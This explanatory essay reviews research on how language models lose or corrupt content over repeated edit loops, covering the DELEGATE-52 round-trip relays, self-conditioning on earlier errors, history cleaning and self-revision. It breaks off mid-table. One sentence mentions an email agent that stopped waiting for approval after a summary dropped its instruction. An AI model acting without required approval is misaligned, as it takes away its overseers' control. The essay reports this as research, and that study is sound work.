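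Every task pairs an instruction with its inverse, so a model that carries out both perfectly ends up with the document it started from. The next task starts from the document the model returned, including any errors. Ten of these round trips make a relay of 20 interactions, and each interaction is one round of the loop.

### One round trip through a ledger

One task asks the model to split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, then merge them back into a single ledger. Suppose the ledger has 200 entries, one of which is $48 for printer ink. The first session splits the ledger into a file for office costs, a file for travel and so on. A fresh session then receives those files and the instruction to merge them, without the original ledger or the earlier conversation. If the first session copied $48 as $84, the second cannot detect the error, and the next round trip starts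 from a ledger with $84 in it.

In the terms used earlier, this is a replace loop with a new instruction in every round. The fresh sessions matter because a model that could still see the original ledger could copy it. Laban made a related point in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, saying that the test isn't simply whether a model can hit "undo". The researchers also consider the design realistic because different people may work on a document over several days without its full history.

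Splitting a ledger loses the original order of its entries, which no model could restore by merging the parts. For edits like this, the instructions require the model to record the order in an extra file. The benchmark excludes irreversible edits, such as improving the style of a report.

A model could also get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To find out how often this happened, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps. In 93.8% of them, the tested model had attempted all or part of the edit. Partial attempts made up 16.7% of the steps, and a partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

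### The reconstruction score

After each round trip, a program compares the returned document with the original. If $s$ is the original, $M$ the model, and $x_k^{\rightarrow}$ and $x_k^{\leftarrow}$ the two instructions in round trip $k$, then

$$\hat{s}_0 = s, \qquad \hat{s}_k = M\big(M(\hat{s}_{k-1};\, x_k^{\rightarrow});\, x_k^{\leftarrow}\big), \qquad \text{score}_k = 100 \times \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_k).$$

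Each score compares the current version with $s$, not with the previous version, so a relay that loses two entries early and then makes no more mistakes keeps the same lowered score to the end.

The function sim is different for each field, because the number of changed characters is a poor measure of damage. Swapping two digits in a ledger changes only two characters but makes an amount wrong, while new spacing or a different style of quotation mark can change many characters without changing the meaning. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a parser for each field, a program that splits the file into its parts (ingredients and steps for a recipe, say) and compares those. They checked each parser by deleting pieces of the document and requiring that the score be no higher than $1 - K/N$ when $K$ of $N$ pieces were removed. A parser may give a lower score than that, so a score of 75 doesn't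 mean that exactly a quarter of the document is wrong, although the paper's headline finding that frontier models "corrupt an average of 25% of document content" could be read that way.

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, and the researchers tested whether a general measure could replace them. On 9,851 returned documents, they compared the parsers' scores with those from word overlap, character differences, embeddings (which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers) and model judges. GPT 5.4 as a judge agreed most closely with the parsers, with a rank correlation of 0.634, but much of that agreement came from easy cases, such as empty or truncated files. Among documents within 20% of the original's length, GPT 5.4's correlation fell to 0.474, and word overlap's was about 0.40. BERTScore, which compares words in context, had a correlation of only 0.284, probably because it read only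 the first 512 tokens.

The judges and the embeddings tended to score damaged documents highly because the documents looked right. This fits Kaliutau's finding that rewording hides a change in meaning from judges. However, the correlations treat the parser's score as correct, so some of the disagreement may come from the parsers. Testers without a parser for a field would do well to check a sample by hand before relying on a judge.

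### Close at the start, far apart at the end

The table gives the scores of four of the 19 models after one round trip and after ten. The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows what each model's score would have been after ten round trips if every trip had reduced it by the same proportion as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | At a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
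| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

GPT 5 led Kimi K2.5 by 0.4 points after the first round trip. By the end, Kimi K2.5 led by almost 16 points, a gap that a test with a single round trip would not have shown.

The difference comes partly from how often each model made a large mistake. Laban and colleagues count a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowers the score by at least 10 points. In the first round trip, 14.9% of GPT 5's relays and 18.5% of Kimi K2.5's had a critical failure. By the tenth, 71.5% of GPT 5's relays had had at least one, compared with 61.3% of Kimi K2.5's.

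Critical failures accounted for more than 80% of the total loss in every model tested, so few individual documents declined as smoothly as the averages did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final score averaged 80.9, yet 62% of its relays never had a critical failure. A user of such a model would mostly get documents back in good condition but occasionally get one with a large part missing or wrong, which is harder to guard against than gradual damage. A report on a feedback loop should give the spread of final scores as well as the mean.

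The kind of damage also changed as models improved. For GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, missing content made up 70 to 73% of the loss. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet it was 22 to 27%, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. The method compares the number of entries before and after, so if an invented entry replaces a lost one, the loss counts as corruption, and the true share of deletions may be somewhat higher. A user can notice that a ledger has shrunk from 200 entries to 150, but has to check the amounts to find the $84.

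### Why the loss slowed down

All four models ended above the figure a constant rate of loss would give, Kimi K2.5 by 25 points and GPT 5 by 7. So the loss accumulated, but each round removed a smaller share of what was left.

The fact that a badly damaged document has little left to lose can't explain the gap, because the calculation already takes a share of what remains instead of a fixed number of points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had plenty left to lose at 81.

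Averaging over easy and hard documents would produce some of the slowdown even if no individual document's losses slowed. If half of the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 10% of their remaining score in every round trip, the average would be 95 after one round trip. At a constant rate of loss, it would fall to 60 after ten, but the actual average would be 67 because the easy half would stay at 100. DELEGATE-52 mixes fields as different as Python and fiction, so this must be happening to some extent. The scores for each field would show how much.

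Losses probably also shrink later in a relay because edits are repeated. There are 2,125 tasks for 310 environments, or about seven each, so a relay of ten round trips usually has to use some of them twice. The timing of critical failures supports this explanation. In each round trip from the third to the sixth, about 9% of the GPT 5.4 relays that hadn't yet had a critical failure had their first. Over the last four round trips, when many of the edits were repeats, that rate was about 4%. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because GPT 5.4's losses had already shrunk before the edits began to repeat, from 5.7% of its score in the first round trip to 4.0% of what remained in the fourth.

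Some documents also improved. Kimi K2.5's drops added up to an average of 42.8 points per relay, but its final score was 35.9 points below 100, so it must have regained about 7 points. The same calculation for GPT 5 gives about 3 points. The paper doesn't examine these recoveries. A model may sometimes have failed to carry out an inverse edit, and a later session may have restored the document when the same edit was repeated.

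### Repeating one edit and rotating several

Laban and colleagues tested repetition separately, using four GPT models and one environment in each of 50 fields. In one version, the relay rotated through all the edits as usual. In the other, each relay repeated a single edit ten times. The researchers ran a separate relay for each edit and averaged the results, so both versions covered the same edits.

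| Model | Rotating edits, after 2 | Rotating edits, after 20 | Single edit, after 2 | Single edit, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.7 | 66.9 | 94.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 94.1 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 89.0 | 56.8 | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 86.2 | 51.4 | 88.1 | 73.9 |

The two versions started level and ended 18 to 23 points apart. (The paper's text gives 20 to 24, which doesn't match its table.) Laban and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks is the main cause of the damage, because each new kind of edit introduces new kinds of error, while a model that repeats one edit settles into a fairly stable cycle.

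The result is large and holds for all four models, but it has a simpler explanation than the word "variety" suggests, which is that rotating the edits eventually exposes every relay to the harmful ones. In an invented environment with seven edits, six do no harm and the seventh destroys 40% of the document the first time it is applied and nothing after that. After one round trip, the average score is 94.3 in both versions, because one relay in seven has undergone the harmful edit. The average stays at 94.3 in the single-edit version because each relay keeps repeating the same edit. In the rotating version, every relay has undergone the harmful edit by the seventh round trip, and the average is 60.

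This produces a gap of 34 points even though the edits don't affect one another. So the experiment shows that a document exposed to more kinds of edit suffers more total damage, but not that switching between edits makes each one more harmful.

A tester could separate the two by applying each edit once to the undamaged document, multiplying the shares that survive, and comparing the product with the rotating relay's score. Only a relay score below that product would mean that the edits make each other worse. Most of the data should already exist, because the researchers ran single round trips for every edit with GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini.

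In a relay, a model's results on ten repeats of one task are a poor guide to its results on ten different tasks. GPT 5.4 appears to keep either 87% or 67% of a document depending on whether the relay repeats one task or uses different ones, and a summary of the results could easily leave out which was done.

### Python and everything else

Python was the clear exception to the losses. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) reports average degradation of less than 1% over the relay in Python, while strong models lost 19 to 34% across all fields.

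This need not conflict with EvaLooop, where models failed more and more Python tasks. In EvaLooop only a summary carries over between rounds, whereas in DELEGATE-52 the code itself passes from session to session, and the model only has to rearrange it without breaking it.

Models also did well in other fields with a strict format. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, documents from science and engineering averaged 97.3, code and configuration files 95.6, and everyday documents such as recipes 89.9. Documents with a lot of repeated phrasing lost slightly less, and those closest to ordinary prose lost slightly more. Each field has its own parser, so some of these differences may come from how strict the parsers are. Laban and colleagues suggest that models do best where developers can check answers automatically and therefore train on them, which would also explain Python's lead.

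In *The hidden corruption tax of AI delegation*, Danjou argues from the results that models' work should be checked automatically, instead of giving up on delegation. Software teams already run such checks on each change because they don't trust human programmers to avoid every mistake. In a ledger, the checks would catch many errors, because a program can compare the number of entries and the total before and after each edit. Writing $84 in place of $48 would change the total, but an entry in the wrong category would pass both checks. For a recipe or a short story, someone would first have to decide what to check, which is close to the work that went into the 52 parsers.

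### Tools didn't help, at least not these tools

In the main experiment, the model had to write out the complete new files in its answer, so it could miscopy any line, including lines the edit didn't affect. Tools ought to help, because an agent that sorts a ledger by running a short program avoids most of that copying.

All four models ended with lower scores when they used tools. GPT 5.4 ended at 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without, GPT 5.2 at 63.4 and 66.1, GPT 5.1 at 52.1 and 60.5, and GPT 4.1 at 40.4 and 49.5. Scores were lower even though tools made irrelevant files easier to ignore, since the models saw only the names of those files and mostly left them unopened.

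The tools available to the model limit what this result shows. The model could read a file, write a whole file, delete one, run Python code or declare the task finished. It had no command for replacing a single passage, which is how coding agents usually edit. GPT 5.4 used code in about half its runs and still copied files out itself in the rest. Microsoft calls the set-up simplified and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of such systems.

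Targeted edits can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tested changes to configuration files that models wrote as lists of lines to remove and add. When the changes were applied strictly, only 2.7% gave a correct result, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. With a more lenient tool, of a kind common in production, 14.0% of the applied changes went in the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring line, with no error message. A third tool, which ignored the line numbers and found each place by its content, got 67.5% right and misplaced none. Whether targeted edits would protect a document in a relay therefore depends heavily on the tool that applies them.

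DELEGATE-52 also lacks a control that runs the same relay but tells the model to return every file unchanged. Any loss in that relay would come from copying alone, and the difference between that relay and the normal one would show how much loss the editing adds.

### Bigger files, irrelevant files and longer runs

To test the effect of document size, Laban and colleagues cut large files from five fields down to six sizes and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at each size. Documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 after one round trip and 91.4 after ten. Documents of 10,000 tokens scored 90.1 after one and 59.9 after ten, so the gap between the two sizes grew from about 7 points to more than 31.

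The size of that gap matters to anyone with long documents, but the loss doesn't speed up, even though the word suggests it does. At a constant rate, the small documents would have ended at 76 and the large ones at 35, a gap of 41 points. Both ended higher. Any repeated loss will separate a good start from a worse one, but here the gap grew more slowly than it would have at a constant rate.

Irrelevant files had a similar effect, which a test with a single round trip would mostly have missed. Each environment normally includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edits don't need. Leaving them out raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 after ten. For GPT 5.2, the gain grew from 0.7 to 8.4 points. GPT 4.1 scored slightly lower without them after one round trip but 2.8 points higher after ten.

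The researchers also extended some relays to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100, and GPT 4.1's fell from 49.3 to 33.3. The loss slowed a great deal but didn't stop. GPT 5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 interactions and 14 in the next 80. Even edits that had already been repeated several times kept causing new errors, so a score that looks almost flat after 20 interactions may still drop substantially.

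A smaller experiment tested nine image models on photographs, using pairs of edits such as changing the leaves to autumn colours and back to green. The best model ended with a score of about 30. These scores come from a visual comparison in which turning a picture black and white lowers the score by 20 to 40 points, so they aren't comparable with the text scores, although the paper compares them.

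### How far the scores apply

The reconstruction score measures how well content survives editing. As with Somers's translations, it doesn't show whether the individual steps were done well. Microsoft also stresses that the researchers didn't measure task completion or user satisfaction.

People also rarely split a ledger and merge it again ten times. They make changes they want to keep, check the result now and then, and correct the errors they notice. The relay omits these checks, so its losses are probably larger than a careful user would see. But its documents are short and its instructions complete, while real work often involves longer documents and incomplete instructions. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test, which seems the right way to read the figures.

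The scores also come from older models. The GPT versions tested date from November 2024 to March 2026, and the strongest models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, all have successors. Final relay scores rose quickly over those sixteen months, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4. Current models may well lose much less, but we can't tell how much less from the published scores.

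Agents that edit office documents showed related problems in two later benchmarks, though neither uses a round-trip relay. In *DocOps* (July 2026), agents often made edits that looked right in isolation, but over many steps they lost track of the whole document, including the order of its pages or sheets. *WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight agent systems in Microsoft Word, and even the strongest scored lower when a task combined several edits in one document.

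## Finding out why accuracy falls from round to round

Accuracy can fall over the rounds of a loop for at least three reasons. A model may make mistakes at a steady rate, and these add up because the loop keeps them. It may do worse as its input grows longer. Or it may make more mistakes because its earlier ones are in the input, which is called self-conditioning. The cause matters because shortening the input won't help a model that makes a mistake every hundred steps regardless of input length.

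### Errors that add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting $H$ steps right in a row is then $p^H$. The horizon is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen level $s$, so

$$p^H = s, \qquad H\ln(p) = \ln(s), \qquad H = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, the horizon is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Near 100%, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that an accuracy gain too small to notice on a short benchmark can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. A higher $s$ gives a shorter horizon. At 99% accuracy, a model has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps and an 80% chance of getting through 22.

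The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself, so one mistake fails the whole task. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration. The first assumption did not hold in the document relays, where losses slowed over the rounds.

Agents that see the results of their actions often correct their own errors, contrary to the assumption of no self-correction. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of desktop and web tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. If a model with 99% accuracy immediately corrected half of its errors, it would perform like one with 99.5% accuracy,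 and its horizon would double to about 138 steps.

However, one unrepaired error was often enough to fail a task, much as the formula assumes. Agents finished 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The comparison is slightly biased against partial recovery, because those runs had at least two errors and a run with no recovery may have had only one.

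### A task that is easy until it is repeated

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues used a task so simple that any decline would have to come from repeating it. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between –99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is –31 and "doubt" is –64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and –7. All the words and replies stay in the conversation, so this is a dialog loop that also receives a new word from outside each round.

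The researchers kept two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update was correct, even if it started from a wrong total. Suppose the model gives a wrong total of 58 after "coach" and then replies –6 after "doubt". The run has failed, but –6 is the right update from 58, so it counts towards turn accuracy. Task accuracy falls whatever causes the errors. Turn accuracy stays level if mistakes merely add up, so a fall in turn accuracy points to another cause.

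In the main experiment, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the formula, a horizon of 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, while a steady 99% would give a horizon of 69 turns.

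Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on, so a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. The difficulty of the individual operations doesn't explain the decline either, because the models could look up words or add two numbers almost perfectly over long runs when that was their only task. They had more trouble keeping a running total. When the researchers supplied the numbers directly, accuracy was much better than on the full task but still fell over time.

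### Rewriting the history

Longer input and self-conditioning could each lower turn accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

If a model does worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when its history is error-free, the cause must be the history's length or something else that grows with it, because there are no earlier mistakes that could lead to more. If accuracy differs between histories of the same length that contain different shares of errors, the errors must be the cause.

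| If the cause were only... | Turn accuracy in an ordinary run | At turn 100 with an error-free history | At turn 100 with more errors planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady errors | Level | Same as turn 1 | No change |
| Longer input | Falls | Lower than turn 1 | No change |
| Self-conditioning | Falls as errors appear | Same as turn 1 | Falls |

The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models lost accuracy both from longer input and from self-conditioning. With an error-free history, their accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it was lower still when a larger share of the history was planted errors.

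Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. The largest ones tested this way, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the researchers planted more errors in the history, so greater size did not prevent self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model continues the pattern it is given, so a history full of wrong sums would lead it to produce more of them. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help.

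They compare this with snowballing hallucinations, where one false statement leads to further false ones. In snowballing, a later error can result entirely from an earlier one. If a model invents a date and then correctly calculates someone's age from it, the age is wrong only because the date was. But turn accuracy excludes such errors, since it accepts a correct update from a wrong total. The fall in turn accuracy therefore means that the models made new mistakes, rather than only carrying old ones forward.

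The experiment shows that visible errors cause more errors, but not how much of the decline in an ordinary run they explain. That depends on how many errors an ordinary run contains, and a history in which half the replies are wrong may have many more than the model would make by itself. A tester could estimate the effect of the errors in an ordinary run by running the loop normally, correcting the replies in a copy of each history, and comparing the model's accuracy on the next turn with each version. The total just before that turn should be the same in both versions, so that the model has the same sum to do.

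### Why thinking may help

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason in writing before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Training thinking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may weaken their tendency to continue whatever text came before. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

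If so, the models may have been using a different method. A model that ignores its earlier totals has to add up all the words again, which it can do because the words are still in the conversation. Under the replace rule, only the latest total is left, so the model could not do this. The remedy may therefore depend on the update rule as well as on the model.

Such a model also makes scoring harder. Under the paper's definition, a reply that replaces a wrong total with the true one counts as an incorrect update, even though a user would want that correction. Recording both whether each reply matches the true total and whether it follows from the previous reply would identify these corrections.

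Gemma 3 models that were asked to reason step by step still self-conditioned when their histories contained artificial reasoning with errors in it. This doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right, because these models lacked the special training and also had the earlier reasoning in their input.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found that deleting a model's earlier reasoning from its input can severely hurt its performance. They had gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls in which it had to carry four large numbers from step to step. The model could finish when its earlier reasoning stayed in the input, but runs without that reasoning usually failed within the first 24 calls.

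The runs also failed when Pai and Xian moved the reasoning, unchanged, into the model's visible messages, so missing information can't be the cause. More likely, gpt-oss-120b relies on having its reasoning in the separate channel its format provides, while the Qwen3 thinking models had learned to work without old reasoning. A tester should check which format the model expects before deleting or moving reasoning, or the result may reflect formatting more than feedback.

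Pai and Xian present their result as evidence that the horizon formula is too pessimistic. The formula predicts a 14% chance of finishing 196 steps at 99% accuracy per step. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers (62%) were correct. But the formula also gives 62% if the model is right 99.75% of the time at each step, so the result shows that the model was very accurate per step and doesn't rule out errors adding up. Another 71 runs on that service never produced an answer, some of them because they were abandoned during development. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

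Other work supports the idea that reasoning models can recover from mistakes already in their context. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that these models often still gave the right answer after errors were planted in their reasoning. Their advantage depends on the task, though. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

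### Shorter histories and prompts to self-check

For models without thinking, Sinha and colleagues tried keeping only the most recent turns in the input. Gemma 3 12B, the only model they report for this test, stayed accurate for longer as they shortened the history. The running sum is ideal for this method because the model needs only the last total, the new word and the dictionary. But cutting the early turns of an agent's conversation might remove the user's instructions.

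Shortening the history also removes old errors, so the gain doesn't show whether the errors or the length had lowered accuracy. A better test would compare a short history with a long one in which the researchers have corrected the old replies.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) builds on the same observation, that a model reasons more reliably with a short input than with a long one full of its earlier output. It proposes regular summaries as a remedy, but a summary can leave out a needed instruction, as happened with the email agent that stopped waiting for approval.

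Telling the model in each turn to verify its previous total, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, helped less. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text made them reach their input limit sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself. The models were already unreliable at adding one number to a total, and recalculating a sum of a hundred numbers is harder.

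### How much length explains

A falling success rate on longer tasks doesn't show whether a model's error rate changes during a task. The 2026 conference slides for *When extended reasoning fails* report 78% accuracy on puzzles with 10 steps, 34% with 30 and under 10% with 50. At a constant error rate per step, 78% at 10 steps would become 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. Accuracy fell faster than that, but the longer puzzles may have had harder steps.

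The opposite mistake is to infer a falling failure rate when the rate for each task is constant. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate, like a radioactive substance with a half-life, but in 2026 he concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show whether it does. As with the document relays, averaging over easy and hard tasks can cause this mistake.

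Zhao gave a model the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer task. Each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning enabled, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Those 24 steps were identical in both tasks, so a constant error rate can't explain the difference.

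In a follow-up, Zhao varied the length of the lists separately from the number of results requested. Longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt but accounted for most of the loss in accuracy, and for about half of it with gpt-oss-20b. Each task required a single answer, not a loop of several rounds, but the result shows that a little extra input can lower accuracy even for a reasoning model. It also qualifies the finding that the largest models had nearly overcome the effect of length, since that finding came from a different task and much larger models.

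The decline can also be sudden. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, found that adding one step to a task changed almost nothing in some settings but made an agent suddenly lose track of the situation in others. Estimating a horizon from short runs could miss such a collapse.

Newer models still lose accuracy as sequences get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code to simulate three-dimensional scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. Its scores fell less when it ran inside Codex CLI, a coding agent, so the software around a model also affects how much accuracy it loses with length. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of length from that of self-conditioning.

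### A counter that never failed, until it did

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, with thinking turned off, and kept the model's answers in the history. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had received so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part separately.

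Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong. The rate of mistakes in copying and adding stayed roughly level. Errors with duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. A single score for the whole answer would have shown accuracy falling, but not that only the handling of duplicates had clearly got worse.

The perfect counter seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that models in the same family quickly failed to keep a running total. Serval attributes the difference to the task, since the total required a lookup and a two-digit addition in every turn, while the counter only had to go up by one. This explanation is convincing, and it means that a perfect counter isn't evidence that a model can keep track of harder things. Pai and Xian's model also had to count its rounds, but without writing the number in its answer, and some runs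 skipped from round 39 to round 48.

Self-conditioning doesn't fully explain the errors with duplicates. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake, the error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 after it. Those error counts are small. A simpler cause was that the task got harder. Repeats 150 or 300 records apart could occur only late in a run, and the model missed many of them. It was no worse late in the run at spotting repeats 5 or 40 records apart. Before blaming feedback for a decline, a tester should check that the later rounds are no harder than the early ones.

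The counter failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each new record. Total length can't be the reason, because the added text raised the typical input at step 100 from about 5,860 tokens to only 6,670, and the undisturbed runs soon passed that length without a counter error. The block separated the model's last answer from the new record, which may have disrupted the simple pattern of adding one, but Serval's follow-up tests didn't settle the cause.

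In another test, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and still added one each time. This is an inherited error, not self-conditioning, because every later update was correct. Those updates would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy, but the runs would count as failures under task accuracy, so reporting only one of the scores would be misleading.

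### When the error is also in the world

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that failures resembled self-conditioning in about 48% of cases in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

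This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the rewritten histories because the researchers labelled the runs by hand, looked only at failures and didn't compare them with runs where the earlier mistake was missing from the record. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it still faces the same difficult page, in which case a clean history wouldn't help.

Cleaning the history can even lower accuracy. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers measured how many of the next few entries the new model got right, including the wrong entry if it was among them.

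The new agent got 50% right with the original history. Accuracy fell to 44% when the history showed the correct value but the plan still contained the wrong one. It was 66% when the mistake stayed visible and a note gave the right answer, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length.

One likely reason is that the cleaned history made the entry look finished, so the agent had no cause to go back to it. But most of the loss was in other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. Writing the note also requires knowing the right answer, which may not be available in a real system.

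The two studies don't conflict. In the running-sum task, an error exists only in the text, so rewriting the text removes it completely. An agent's mistake may also be in a file, a booking or a database, where it has to be corrected separately.

### Asking a model to improve its own answer

When a model repeatedly revises its own draft with no other input, each round depends on the model's ability to find mistakes it just made.

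A 2025 forum post, which deserves less weight than a full study, describes a small test of this. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing in 144 sequences of ten rounds. In some sequences, the model received only its previous output and a request to review and improve it. In the others, the author added one outside check in round three, such as a calculation, a looked-up fact or the result of running code.

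Without the outside check, the amount of text that changed between rounds fell by about 55% from the early rounds to the late ones. The author says that answers to questions with a known solution didn't become more accurate, and that wrong answers often stayed wrong but were worded more neatly. After the check, the amount of text that changed rose by 28%.

The post gives no accuracy figures for its important claim, the one about persistent errors. The amount of change is a poor measure of improvement, because a good editor also changes less as a draft nears completion. Any new text in round three might have made the model rewrite more, even if the text contained no useful information. A third group of sequences with an irrelevant insertion would have tested that.

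Controlling for the effect of receiving any hint can make a large difference. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which agents corrected 35.6% of errors with no hint, 46.3% with an empty hint and 78.7% with a correct one. About a quarter of the correct hint's apparent benefit therefore came from receiving a hint at all.

Serval included this kind of control in a test of outside reminders. With irrelevant text disrupting every step, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when a reminder of the exact count came before each record, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. Something in the reminder's content therefore helped, rather than the extra text.

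A single reminder was much less reliable. Serval gave it just after the first mistake in each of the 15 runs that had one. The counter stayed correct to the end in four runs, recovered for at least five steps and then failed again in four, and never recovered in five. This casts doubt on the forum author's suggestion that a single check can keep a loop on course. Repeated reminders are also demanding to provide, because they came from a program that always had the right count.

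Models can sometimes improve without outside information. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) inserted a new turn into the reasoning of two 7-billion-parameter models, at a point chosen by a trained method. This raised their average accuracy on mathematics tests by 1.8 to 15.2 points. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 47.5%. Unlike asking ten times for a better draft, this method interrupts the reasoning before the model has settled on an answer.

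*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports results from a repair loop for agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Average success across eight repetitions of the experiment rose from 51.8% to 64.0%, and the number of tasks solved in all eight rose from 23 to 43. But the loop could make up to three attempts at each task, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. A fair comparison would give the original agent the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them.

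## How repetition treats fixed and random changes

Over many rounds of a loop, a change that a tester repeats exactly may alter the text more than one that varies randomly, even if both do equal harm to a single paraphrase. Suppose one tester puts the bridge report in capitals before each paraphrase, and another adds a few new typos each time. Over 20 rounds, the capitals may keep pushing the text in one direction, while the effects of the typos may partly cancel.

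### Where the randomness comes from

A deterministic perturbation is $X' = g(X)$ and a stochastic one is $X' = g(X, Z)$, where $X$ is the text and $Z$ is a random draw. Fixing $Z$ makes a stochastic perturbation deterministic. A reader cannot tell from the word "brigde" alone whether it came from a random draw or from a rule that always swaps "d" and "g".

Software documentation may use these terms differently. Tran classes even random typos as deterministic if their random seed is set. Perturbations made by asking a model to rewrite the text are non-deterministic, because the same request can return different wording.

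The library's seed defaults to zero, and its random number generator restarts with every call. A tester who doesn't set a seed therefore gets the same random numbers in every round, and a text that hasn't changed gets the same typos again. To get new typos, the tester needs a different seed for each run and round.

Randomness can also come from sampling the output and from the hardware that runs the model. The table leaves out the hardware for now.

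| | Greedy decoding | Sampled decoding |
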